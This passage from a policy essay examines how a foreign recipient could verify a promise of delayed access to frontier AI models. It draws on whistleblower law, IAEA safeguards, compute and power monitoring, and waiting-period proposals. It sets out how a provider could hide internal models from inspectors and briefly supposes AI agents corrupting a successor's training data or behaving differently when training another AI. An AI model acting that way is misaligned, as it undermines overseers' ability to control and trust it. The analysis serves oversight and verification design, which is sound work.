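They had sued under the False Claims Act, which lets private people sue on the government's behalf over false claims for public money and keep a share of what the government recovers. The government can take over the case, as it did here, and can then demand the company's records, so the person who sues doesn't need all the evidence at the start.

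Neither of the two had worked for Wyeth. Lauren Kieff had been a hospital sales representative for AstraZeneca, a competitor, and William St. John LaCorte was a doctor in New Orleans. Wyeth could conceal its discounts from Medicaid but had to offer them to thousands of hospitals, so many people outside the company could learn of them. A hidden AI model has no customers, so a recipient would depend much more on people inside the company to reveal it, and they have more to lose than a competitor's former sales representative.

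### What a lag guarantee would need to borrow

In the Wyeth case, the rules specified what a best price was, so a court could compare the reported number with the real one and calculate the money owed. A lag guarantee could be equally definite if it used the date of first internal use and agreed test scores. An insider could then report that K7 entered service on 14 May and that the declaration gave a later date, without having to explain why the delay mattered.

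Medicaid's loss on each pill could be calculated, but nobody can say exactly how much a ministry loses by getting a model 90 days late. The parties could avoid arguing over the amount by setting a daily penalty in the contract. At a hypothetical rate of $5 million a day, a 100-day delay would cost the provider $500 million. If the recipient paid an eighth of that to whoever exposed the delay, that person would receive $62.5 million, far more than the value of the shares Kokotajlo risked.

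A reward that grows with the penalty would also give an insider a reason to wait. An engineer who knew about the breach from day 1 could earn ten times as much by reporting it on day 100 as on day 10. The contract could base the reward on only the first 30 days of delay, or pay most of it to the first person to report. It should also deny a reward to anyone who helped plan the concealment.

The False Claims Act doesn't protect a foreign state's money, so the recipient couldn't rely on it directly. A contract wouldn't be enough to protect the insider either, because a company and a foreign ministry can't suspend American criminal law. Congress would have to do that. It could also make it illegal for a company to sign a false declaration under the guarantee, and let insiders sue over one and keep a share of the penalty.

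Making false declarations illegal would also help protect employees who report them to an American agency, because they would be reporting a violation of law. Employees in California could rely on state law, and others could rely on the 2016 immunity for trade secrets or, if it passed, the proposed federal act. The recipient of AI access would still have to accept that the report went to an American official and not to its own ministry.

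The threat of a lawsuit might deter a company from lying, but a lawsuit would be too slow to get the model delivered. The first Wyeth case dates from 2003, and the settlement came 13 years later, while a recipient with a 180-day guarantee needs an answer within weeks. The statute could therefore let the official pass the insider's information to the embedded evaluator, who would check it against the company's access logs and computing records and send the recipient only the usual certificate. The recipient would learn that the promise was "not met" but not who had reported it, and the insider would not have told a foreign government anything.

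## How nuclear inspectors look for what a declaration leaves out

A recipient can't rely on an insider coming forward. Inspectors at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have had to look for hidden nuclear activity without relying on one, and they have more experience than anyone else in checking whether a government has declared everything it should. Under a system called safeguards, states that have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the agency and let it check those declarations.

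A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. If a company lists two models with the right dates and scores but is also using a third, the declaration is correct but incomplete. An inspector can test correctness by working through the list, but testing completeness means searching for things that are not on the list, without knowing where they are or whether they exist.

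Richard Hooper, who ran the IAEA's reform programme in the 1990s, writes that until the early 1990s inspectors counted the material at each declared site and compared it with the state's accounts, on the "tacit assumption" that the state's first report was complete (IAEA, 2003). The agency had the right to look further, since its agreements covered all of a state's nuclear material, but it had little ability to do so. People long misunderstood this legal authority, and it later came under challenge again, according to the Arms Control Association's *The IAEA’s State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*. A lag guarantee should therefore give inspectors an explicit right to look for undeclared models.

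### Iraq, North Korea and South Africa

After the 1991 Gulf War, UN Security Council resolution 687 sent IAEA inspectors into Iraq. At the Tuwaitha research centre, they found that the declared reactor fuel appeared intact. But Iraq had also been running a secret weapons programme and had failed to declare the significant nuclear activities behind it, as the Vienna research centre VCDNP (2023) recounts. By the second round of inspections, Iraq was obstructing access to a site where it was hiding part of its uranium enrichment work. An auditor who had checked only the declared fuel would have found nothing wrong. Inspectors had the access needed to expose the rest only because Iraq had lost a war, and a recipient can't expect that kind of access to a provider.

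Inspectors found signs of an omission in North Korea's first report, submitted on 4 May 1992, by comparing samples of plutonium with samples of the liquid waste left from separating it from used reactor fuel. The two had to agree. The report listed a nearly finished plant where, according to the IAEA's briefing to the Security Council, North Korea said it had separated a small quantity of plutonium in 1990. According to the IAEA's summary of the case, the sample results didn't fit the declaration and suggested that North Korea had more plutonium than it admitted.

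The United States then gave the agency satellite images of two structures missing from the report. Both looked like places to store nuclear waste, and North Korea had planted trees to disguise them, according to a United Nations account. When the agency asked to visit, North Korea refused because they were military buildings. The agency's head, Hans Blix, demanded a "special inspection", and North Korea rejected that too.

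The agency's board backed Blix on 25 February 1993, 297 days after North Korea's declaration. After the same delay, a model that a provider was already using but left out of its declaration would be at least 117 days overdue under a 180-day guarantee. Ten years later, the agency still couldn't say whether North Korea's declaration had been complete. A lag guarantee should therefore treat a refused inspection as a breach after a fixed time, perhaps the two weeks suggested above for an evaluator's missing records.

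South Africa let inspectors into every place they asked to see, including closed facilities, and gave them a long summary of past production, imports and transfers, according to the IAEA's 1992 report. The work was still difficult. South Africa had already dismantled its bombs, melted the uranium into ingots and put them in a safe, as a former inspector recalled in a transcript published by PNNL, an American government laboratory. It presented these ingots as part of its opening inventory. Inspectors could count them, but had to reconstruct years of production to work out what the uranium had been used for and whether South Africa had produced more of it.

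Even with this help, the check took years. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) records that member states had asked South Africa to keep cooperating. *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (Heinonen, 2014) notes that inspectors were still checking whether the country had declared all the low-enriched uranium it had produced.

A lag guarantee would have the same problem on its first day, because the provider would already have models in use. The recipient would need training records from before the agreement, and should ask the provider to preserve them as soon as negotiations begin. Otherwise, the provider would have time to alter or delete them before inspections start.

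### What the Additional Protocol added

In May 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which states can add to their existing safeguards agreement. It gives inspectors more information, more access and new technical tools. The table pairs its main powers, as Hooper describes them, with measures that might serve the same purpose for AI.

| Power under the Additional Protocol | Possible equivalent for a lag guarantee |
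|---|---|
| Information and access covering everything from uranium mines to nuclear waste | A register of every data centre the company owns or rents |
| Short-notice access to all buildings on a nuclear site | Short-notice access to every computing hall at a registered data centre |
| Information on research related to nuclear fuel | A list of large training runs, including failed ones |
| Information on the manufacture and export of sensitive technology | Sales records from chip makers |
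| Environmental samples from beyond declared sites | None that works after the fact |

The last row shows the most serious gap. Nuclear work leaves physical traces that inspectors can sample later, but a chip that ran a secret model last month looks exactly like one that answered customers' questions. Inspectors would therefore have to install recording equipment beforehand.

The agency also began to assess each state as a whole, as well as site by site. It compares the state's declaration with inspection results, scientific papers, news reports, satellite images and information from other governments, then follows up on anything that doesn't fit. A recipient could do much of this itself with the published proofs, system cards and press reports described in earlier sections.

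Assessing a state as a whole also helps inspectors detect when it moves material from one site to another to cover a shortage during an inspection. A company could move a secret model to another data centre much faster, over the network, so inspectors would need records from all its sites for the same hours.

Inspectors can take a long time to conclude that a country has left nothing out of its declaration. According to Hiroshima for Peace figures from the early 2020s, the IAEA had concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 72 countries. It was still looking for undeclared activities in another 60. For 45 countries without an Additional Protocol, it could vouch only for the material they had declared. About a quarter of a century after the protocol was introduced, the agency gave its strongest assurance for only 41% of these 177 countries. A recipient waiting 180 days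 for a model will usually have to act without full assurance.

The IAEA relaxes its detection deadlines once it trusts a state's declaration. It used to aim to detect the diversion of plutonium in used fuel within three months, roughly the time a state would need to make the plutonium usable in a weapon. It now allows a year if it is satisfied that the state has no hidden facilities. A lag guarantee could likewise start with monthly inspections and move to quarterly ones after a few years without violations, provided the interval between inspections stays well below the promised lag.

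### What could play the part of nuclear material

Inspectors need something to count that a provider can't do without and can't easily hide. According to Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, data and algorithms take up very little space and electricity has too many other uses. Advanced AI chips are better suited because they are specialised and, in large numbers, fill big buildings. Their supply is also unusually concentrated. Belfield notes that many steps in making them involve only one to three companies, while each of the sensitive nuclear goods under export control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

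Baker and colleagues adapt the IAEA's approach into four checks:

- the declared computing work is what the company says it is;
- that work follows the rules;
- the known data centres did no other large-scale work;
- the company has no large hidden data centres.

A company that wants to cheat will target the weakest check. Some researchers think inspectors could verify a rule requiring a developer to share its best-performing models internationally. A lag guarantee is the same rule with a delay, so an inspector would also have to confirm that the developer has no better model than the ones it has declared.

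Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) offer the fullest draft of such a system in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They propose a coalition led by the United States and China to stop the most dangerous AI development. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. States would report training runs above 10²² operations in advance and ban those above 10²⁴. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips.

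A lag guarantee requires the register and the reports but not the ban. The recipient needs to know only that a run took place and which model it produced, so the guarantee doesn't require the review that *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests, in which inspectors check all the code used in training on monitored computers.

Inspectors could begin visiting data centres now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable", but warns that it takes a lot of labour and can't be continuous. Between visits, inspectors would have to rely on records.

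### A sum for one company

To compare declared work with chip capacity, an inspector first works out how much computing the company could have done. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives the standard formula:

operations = peak speed of one chip × utilisation × seconds × number of chips

A chip's utilisation is the share of its peak speed that it achieves. A hypothetical company has a million chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, about that of an H100. At 40% utilisation, the chips do about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations a day, or 3.1 × 10²⁷ in 90 days.

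Suppose the company's records explain 95% of the quarter's computing. The unexplained 5% is about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, which is more than the 10²⁶ at which California's SB 53 begins to apply. The company could therefore use the unexplained computing alone to train a model big enough for the law to cover. To rule that out, the inspector would have to account for about 97% of the quarter's computing. Over 180 days, the inspector would have to account for more than 98%, because the same secret run would be a smaller share of the total.

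Utilisation is the weak point in this calculation. If the inspector assumes 40% and the company really achieves 42%, the company can do 5% more computing than the inspector thinks, which is enough to hide the whole secret run. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation can vary from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work and the equipment. One remedy they suggest is to assume that the company did its declared work efficiently. A company that claimed to have worked slowly would then have to explain the leftover chip-hours. This could raise false alarms about honest but inefficient companies, so they suggest giving those companies technical help.

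### Meters and recorders

Two studies from the autumn of 2026 tested whether electricity use can reveal training. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated the power use of whole data centres. When the operator made no attempt to hide training, the paper's method caught at least 96% of training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The best disguise tested hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87% of runs. In small-scale training, the disguise also required 93% to 267% more computing for the same result.

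In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) measured the current flowing to a real chip for 23.4 hours. A detector shown only examples of permitted work flagged at least 99.9% of the periods of AI training, including training under five disguises.

These results are encouraging, though one study relied on simulation and the other on about a day of recordings. Both also treat training as the suspicious activity. A frontier company trains models all the time, so these methods would constantly flag most of its sites. The provider could help by setting aside some data centres only for serving customers, where any training would be suspicious. Inspectors could then spend their time on the other sites and match each training run to a declared model.

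Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a way to create the lasting trace that computing lacks. Devices on every cable into a data centre would record a short fingerprint of all the traffic. The company would keep the data itself. Inspectors could later pick fingerprints at random and ask the company to show, inside a secure facility, that its declared work produced that traffic. If the company has misreported a share *p* of its records and inspectors check *k* of them, then:

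chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

With 3,200 checks, inspectors would have a 96% chance of catching a company that had misreported one record in a thousand. The inspectors would see only fingerprints, so they couldn't steal the model.

The device is still a design, and it would detect secret work only when the results left the data centre. A model might spend months improving its successor there while sending out very little.

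### Using a hidden model takes far less computing than training it

Training a frontier model takes so much computing that it should leave a gap in the accounts, but using the model may not. A model needs roughly two operations per parameter (one of its trained numbers) for each token it writes. OpenAI's agents wrote 130 billion tokens to solve the Navier–Stokes problem. If their model used a trillion parameters for each token (an invented figure), this took about 2.6 × 10²³ operations. The million chips in the example could do that in 11 minutes, which is 0.008% of their work for the quarter.

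That estimate is too low, because agents also read a great deal and chips run less efficiently when writing text. But even a hundred times as much would be under 1% of the company's computing. A company could use a secret model to solve one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and an inspector who had accounted for 97% of its computing would not notice.

Secret internal models can also run on the same chips that serve customers. A power meter may distinguish training from answering requests, but it wasn't designed to identify which model is answering or whether the request came from a customer or an employee. Monitoring the chips is therefore a poor way to establish when a model was first used internally.

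The guarantee could get around this by finding models through their training runs and dating them from company records. The company would have to account for each large training run with a declared model or a documented failure. The evaluator who issues the certificates would then check the access logs for each model's first use. If the logs were missing, the contract could presume that staff began using the model on the day its pretraining ended. That date would usually be earlier than the real one, so the company would have a strong reason to keep good logs.

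### Copies, better methods and hidden sites

Stealing uranium reduces the stock it was taken from, but copying a model leaves the original in place, so nothing is missing from the accounts. Inspectors could confirm every declared copy and still not know whether there was another. An undeclared copy needs chips before it can do much work, but as the calculation above shows, it may not need many.

A company can also greatly improve an existing model by training it further, which may take far less computing than training a new one. Scher and colleagues therefore set a lower limit for further training than for training from scratch, at 10²³ operations. For the company in the example, that is 0.003% of a quarter's computing, far too little to show up in the accounts.

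Better training methods make the problem worse. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three every year. The table applies that rate to a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, assuming the company keeps the same million chips.

| Years from now | Operations needed for the same ability | Share of the company's computing in one quarter |
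|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 3.2% |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1% |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 0.4% |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 0.1% |

Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer alone, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, find that most proposals base their limits on the amount of computing used in training and accept that these limits will need regular revision, with suggestions ranging from once a year to every couple of months.

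This trend weakens a lag guarantee less than it weakens a ban, which fails if anyone can secretly build a model with a fixed, dangerous level of ability. The recipient of a lag guarantee cares about the provider's best model. That model will probably still take a lot of computing to train, because companies have generally used better methods to build more capable models with as much computing as they can get. The exception would be a company with a secret method for training its best model with little computing, and that company would also have the most to hide.

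The accounts also cover only the data centres that inspectors know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think many of the rest are traceable too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for, as many as the company in the example owns.

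Larger hidden sites would be easier for inspectors to find. Satellites reliably spot data centres with about 10,000 H100s or more because of their large cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 has cooling like that of a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. If the owner is deliberately hiding the site, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out even one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s would take about 29 days to do 10²⁶ operations, and 10,000 would take most of a year.

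A listed company would struggle to hide a site of 100,000 chips from its investors, suppliers and electricity company. Hiding it would be much easier if the company's government helped, for example by calling the site a military installation, as North Korea did.

### Inspecting the stronger side

Nuclear safeguards began in the 1960s to reassure countries that exported nuclear technology, and the importers let inspectors in. The Non-Proliferation Treaty kept much the same arrangement. States that give up nuclear weapons accept inspection of all their nuclear material, while the recognised nuclear powers accept only limited, voluntary checks. In a lag guarantee, the recipient gives something up but needs inspectors to visit the provider instead.

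The IAEA reports serious violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto enforcement. A recipient of promised access would face a similar problem under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. Surprise inspections would need approval from an executive council that initially consists of those two countries and acts only by consensus. If the United States had made the promise, it could block an inspection of its own companies.

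Powerful states have accepted inspections before. Under arms control treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's nuclear forces and told each other where their nuclear bases were. But each had weapons the other wanted to count, and a recipient without a frontier AI programme has nothing equivalent to offer.

The provider's government will want to inspect the recipient's data centres, presumably for proof that the recipient has really stopped frontier development. The recipient could agree on condition that the same inspectors visit the provider's data centres, with the same notice and powers. If the provider kept the inspectors out, the recipient could too.

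The provider would still worry about spying. To address a similar worry, the IAEA has had inspectors read the logs of their measuring devices on site, under the owner's supervision. Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same in data centres and letting the company take apart a random sample of the devices to check that they do nothing but measure. With those protections, a provider would find it hard to argue that an electricity meter threatened its secrets.

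## Proposals to limit how far private models may run ahead of public ones

The methods described so far are all for finding or dating a hidden model. A law could instead limit how far a company's private models may get ahead of its public ones, so that a recipient would lose less if it failed to detect a hidden model. On 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed a waiting period before a new model may help build a stronger one. Two days later, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel proposed that the public should have the model during the wait. Both proposals were meant to improve safety, not to support promises to foreign states, and neither limits how long a company may keep a finished model to itself.

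### Amodei's waiting period

The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models. Amodei treats this as a matter of degree. Companies have for years used models for routine jobs such as writing code to filter training data. At the extreme, a model could build its successor, which would build the next one, without any human intervening or understanding the process. Amodei thinks that AI may soon be capable of this and that no company should let it happen.

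*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes a proposal for a law that would set a wait of "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially". During the wait, a company could not use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer.

Anthropic has started with a 14-day wait, counted from the end of training, as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. Anthropic may still use the new model for safety and security work during the wait, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Häggström finds 14 days absurdly short because, if humans lose control of AI after six more generations of models, six such waits would delay that loss by 84 days.

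Even a 60-day wait for each new model would slow a company less than it seems to, because its researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Gould and Bostock (2026) tested this in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, using a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project. In that model, 60-day waits delayed superintelligence by 126 days in total, and 14-day waits delayed it by 37.

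In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) gives the project's own estimates. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians from wide ranges, and they generously assume that the wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Lifland likes the idea but wants a longer wait.

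A company could exploit the word "significantly". If the law counted a gain of five points on an agreed index as significant, the company could give its researchers one four-point upgrade after another and never have to wait. To prevent this, the law would have to compare each new model with the best one that had already completed its wait.

Another of Amodei's principles might help a recipient more. It would require companies to complete a risk assessment each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. These assessments would leave a dated record close to the model's first internal use, and none of the current laws requires that date.

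### Patel's amendment

*Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026) supports the wait and adds the condition that no model could help build its successor until the public had been using it for at least 90 days. Companies would not have to release every model they trained, and they could take time to make a model honest and build safeguards before releasing it.

Suppose Company A, the fictional company from the sample declaration, finishes training a model called K9 on 1 March 2028 and its staff start using it that day. The table shows when K9 could first help build a stronger model.

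| Rule | If Company A releases K9 on 1 June 2028 | If Company A never releases K9 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's experiment, 14 days | 15 March | 15 March |
| Amodei's law, 60 days | 30 April | 30 April |
| Amodei's law, 90 days | 30 May | 30 May |
| Patel's amendment, 90 days of public use | 30 August | Never |

Under Amodei's law, Company A can start using K9 to develop a successor at the end of May, whether or not anyone outside the company knows about K9. Under Patel's amendment, each day Company A delays releasing K9 also delays its use in AI research, and if the company never releases K9, it can never use it for that research.

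What counts as releasing "the model" matters a good deal. In Patel's example, Anthropic could not use Mythos for AI research unless Fable was also in public use, so releasing a restricted version would be enough. Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026, so Anthropic could have used Mythos 5 for AI research from 7 September, 90 days later. If the 18 days of the American export ban didn't count as public use, the date would have been 25 September. An older model handles most cybersecurity requests made to Fable 5, so a recipient would want the law to specify how far the public version may fall short in each field.

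### Why Patel expects the gap to widen

Patel notes that a lag of the same number of months will hide more capability as progress speeds up. If models improve by two points a month, a three-month lead equals six points. If progress became twice as fast and the lead also grew to six months, it would equal 24 points.

Patel expects the lead in months to grow too, because releasing a model will become a greater burden for a company and benefit it less. To release a model, the company has to build safeguards and interfaces, arrange secure hosting with cloud providers, and deal with lawyers and publicity. It also has to train the model to do things that customers want but AI researchers don't need, such as designing slides. This tedious work takes effort away from building the next model. Once AI can replace whole jobs, each release may also anger another group of workers and provoke the government,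 while a model kept inside the company attracts less attention.

A company may expect to earn far more by reaching superintelligence first than by selling its current models. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) quotes a passage in which Patel cites a leaked investor letter from the fund Situational Awareness. According to the letter, Anthropic's own staff and systems account for about a third of the world's use of Claude, up from under a tenth in the first half of 2026. The fund also estimates that training, experiments and Anthropic's own use of Claude take up over 70% of the company's computing power.

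OpenAI has been open about the value of using a model before the public can. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads its coding product Codex, wrote in September that Astra was "probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn’t generally available". *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) reports that he said the model had raised productivity so much that the team brought some plans forward by six months. His comments were partly advertising for a product that had just gone on sale, but the advantage he described also gives OpenAI a good reason to keep its next model private for longer.

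The dates from 2026 don't yet show the gap widening. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview after 42 days, and by OpenAI's account its September model was at most 11 days old when the public heard of it. But these are models the companies chose to announce, so they are poor evidence about the ones Patel worries about. Customers still account for about two thirds of Claude's use, if the letter is right, and Anthropic would struggle without that income.

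### What a company could still do with a secret model

Patel's amendment would stop a secret model from building its successor, but Company A could use K9 for anything else for as long as it liked. It could design drugs, trade shares or look for flaws in other countries' software. It could also sell K9 to its own government's armed forces, which might worry a recipient more than the research would.

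Company A could also train better models without using K9. If its best public model is K8, its researchers could use K8 to build K10, finish it in December 2028 and keep it secret too. The public would still have K8, while the company would have two better models. The amendment would slow the growth of the private lead, since K8 is a weaker assistant than K9, but would not limit its size.

Amodei's proposal, as worded, leaves another gap because it covers only help with future *frontier* models. A company could perhaps use K9 to train the cheaper models it sells, as one of the researchers interviewed about automated AI research had predicted. Its customers would get better products while K9 stayed private.

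The amendment still addresses a recipient's worst fear, that the provider will use its lead to extend it. If companies obeyed the amendment, every model they used to build another would already have been on sale for three months. The recipient would then need the lag guarantee mainly for finished models that a company was using for purposes other than building new ones.

### Opening up the research itself

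A much more ambitious approach would let outsiders watch the research. The AI Futures Project's Plan A is an arms control deal in which the United States and China would regulate frontier AI together. Its central idea is "total research transparency". As a METR staff member describes it on the blog Planned Obsolescence, this means roughly that everyone can see anything an AI researcher can see and run any experiment a researcher can run. Model weights and customers' data would stay protected.

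Total transparency is the most open of four possible arrangements. The table's last column gives the project's very rough guesses at how much algorithmic progress would leak to outsiders.

| Arrangement | What outsiders would get | What a recipient would learn about hidden models | Share of algorithmic progress that leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all code, methods and experimental results, almost immediately | Nearly every training run, as it happened | 67% |
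| Filtered transparency | Reports that American and Chinese auditors had approved, perhaps with redactions | Whatever the auditors left in the reports | 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Use of finished models; researchers and auditors stay inside the data centre | Very little | 14% |
| Shutdown of large-scale AI research | Use of existing models | That there should be no new model to claim | None, because there is no new progress |

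Consumers would keep access to frontier AI under any of these arrangements. This access may be the most important kind of transparency, because people learn much more about a model by using it than by reading test results or a description of its behaviour. For example, a ministry could try a model on its own tax records or power grid software, which evaluators are unlikely to have included in their tests.

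The METR staff member's experience shows how little a report can convey. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR had to send companies a questionnaire, and every question had to relate obviously to the risk of misaligned AI. It couldn't simply ask a company to describe its training process, although the answer might have raised better questions. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the companies' answers, and for months only a small group at METR could see all the information. A friend compared the exercise to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking the owner whether they knew of any doors that might be unlocked.

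Direct use, by contrast, would let a recipient learn a great deal about the models it could use but nothing about any others. Consumer access therefore has to come with a way to see the full list of models.

Under one part of the total transparency plan, data centres that serve customers would run only approved models, and AI systems that help with AI research would run in separate centres open to outside scrutiny. Running an unlisted model would be a violation however little computing it used, whereas inspectors relying on nuclear-style accounting could miss a hidden model that used too little computing to notice. Inspectors would still need equipment that could recognise an unlisted model.

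The plan would also limit data leaving research centres to about one megabyte a second, to make weights harder to steal. This is a modest barrier on its own, since copying out a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take about 12 days. But a thief would need the whole connection throughout, and everything that left would also go into a public database.

The METR staff member calls total transparency "a very tall order", because companies would lose very valuable trade secrets and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. A more limited system built on outside auditing is more likely. Total transparency would give a recipient a very useful threat, since the recipient could restart its own programme with everyone else's methods if the provider broke its promise. The provider's government would presumably object for the same reason.

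A less demanding compromise would give perhaps ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model that a company still used internally. If the recipient of the promise could nominate some of these researchers, it would learn about each model on the company's list and could try it, without the company having to put the model on general sale.

### Misuse, rivals and copying

Many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI already think their best models are too dangerous to release. Patel argues that such models are far too dangerous to build their own successors, because if a company's monitors can't catch a model helping someone make a biological weapon, they can't be relied on to catch a group of AI agents corrupting the next model's training data.

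This argument is strong for models that might act against their developers, but weaker for models that do as they're told. An obedient model that knows how to make a biological weapon is fairly safe when only a company's own engineers can use it, but dangerous if a terrorist can. Before releasing a model publicly, the company has to stop users from tricking it into helping them kill people, which its engineers are not trying to do. Patel therefore isn't quite right to describe the problems of public release as a subset of those that a company must solve before it trusts a model to build another.

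AdamYedidia, who finds the amendment persuasive overall, doubts that 90 days of public release without trouble would be strong evidence that a model can safely build its successor. Customers mostly give a model ordinary work, and it may behave differently when its task is to train another AI.

Companies that slow down also risk losing their lead. Parekh reports that Amodei thinks only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and that their lead over China seldom exceeds six to twelve months. If a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days, as Gould and Bostock calculate, and China doesn't slow down, the wait would use up about 35% to 70% of that lead. Patel's amendment would probably use up more, because companies would have to prepare each model for release before its 90 days began.

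Lifland thinks the United States can't solve this problem alone, because making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress and the American lead is much shorter than that. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, Lifland would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable. A recipient should want both countries in the agreement, since an American government that feared losing to China would be tempted to suspend any limit on its own companies.

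Public release also makes it easier for competitors to copy a model by distillation. Patel would let the released version refuse to do frontier AI research, so that foreign rivals couldn't use it to overtake American companies during the lag. This wouldn't stop distillation in other fields, and openness about internal models might show rivals which research to copy. The harm from that openness depends on how much rivals already know. The Manhattan Project stayed secret from most of Congress but not from the Soviet Union, and AI companies may likewise be hiding more from the public than from foreign intelligence services.

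Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that good examples from one company will be enough. Amodei argues that Anthropic can improve the whole industry by leading it, because rivals copy its practices to compete for staff. Mowshowitz answers that leading also draws rivals into a race to superintelligence, that Anthropic's best practices are still "woefully inadequate", and that a company could set an example from second place. Anthropic describes its current steps as experiments, so it could end them without breaking a promise.

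Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that a federal law should set a minimum and leave states free to go further. If Congress adopted only the waiting period, California could add Patel's condition. Mowshowitz and Amodei also want companies to remain liable for the harm they cause, though liability would do little for a recipient that had suffered only a delay.

### Choosing a clock for the guarantee

If a guarantee of access starts at a model's public release, a recipient can easily check it because the release is visible, but the provider can just as easily delay access by postponing the release. On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. According to Parekh, the pause will last until the company has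 better systems for detecting misuse. If Anthropic had made such a guarantee, the pause would have left recipients with no date on which to expect any later model, without breaking the company's promise.

Anthropic had a respectable reason for the pause. But under its 14-day rule, it can use a new model to build the next one after two weeks, while its customers can't get that model at all. The pause and the rule may each make AI safer, but together they could widen the gap between Anthropic's internal models and the ones a recipient can use.

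The alternative is to start the clock at first internal use and add a legal limit on the private lead. Let *B*(*d*) again be the best score of any model in internal use by day *d*, and let *P*(*t*) be the best score of any model on public sale on day *t*. If the law lets a company keep its lead for at most *M* days, the company complies when:

*P*(*t*) ≥ *B*(*t* − *M*)

This rule is the same as the one for the evaluator's certificate, except that it uses a public model instead of the supplied one. If *M* is no longer than the promised lag, a recipient that can buy public models will get what it was promised without any special delivery. The recipient would still need the guarantee in case the provider's government cut off foreign customers or the public version left out something important.

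Under a 120-day limit, Company A would have to sell a model as good as K9 by 29 June 2028. The table compares the two arrangements for a 180-day guarantee.

| | Clock starts at public release | Clock starts at first internal use, with a 120-day legal limit |
|---|---|---|
| K9 due if Company A releases it on 1 June | 28 November 2028 | 28 August 2028 |
| K9 due if Company A never releases it | Never | 28 August 2028; the company breaks the law after 29 June if it sells nothing as good |
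| What the recipient can check itself | The release date and the quality of the public model | The quality of the public and supplied models |
| How the provider can gain time | Release late, release a weaker version or release nothing | Hide the model, give a false date or describe real work as testing |
| What the recipient must take on trust | That the company will release its best model | That the list of models is complete, the dates are right and the government will enforce the limit |

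The parties could also combine the legal limit with a contractual lag that starts at public release. If the limit is *M* days and the lag is *L* days, delivery would come at most *M* + *L* days after the company first uses the model. A limit of 120 days and a lag of 60 would give the same 180 days in total. The recipient could check the 60-day lag itself, but whoever enforces the 120-day limit would still have to know when the company first used the model.

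A limit in days allows a larger capability gap as AI progress speeds up. The law could instead limit the lead to a number of points on a capability benchmark. With a limit of six points, a company could stay three months ahead when the frontier gained two points a month, but only six weeks ahead when it gained four. However, the company would have a reason to test its internal models carelessly and report low scores, whereas a date is harder to misreport. A law could use both limits and apply whichever was reached first.

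Some models will be too dangerous to sell, and Amodei wants the government to be able to block both releases and internal use. If it blocked only the release, a company could keep the model to itself indefinitely. The limit should therefore require the company, by the deadline, either to offer an equally good model or to stop using its own for anything except safety research. The guarantee could apply the same rule to the recipient's copy. The rule extends Patel's argument from AI research to every other use, though inspectors would find it hard to confirm that a company had stopped.

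A legal limit would also help employees who wanted to report a hidden model, because they would be reporting that the provider broke the law, not just that it was late in giving promised access.

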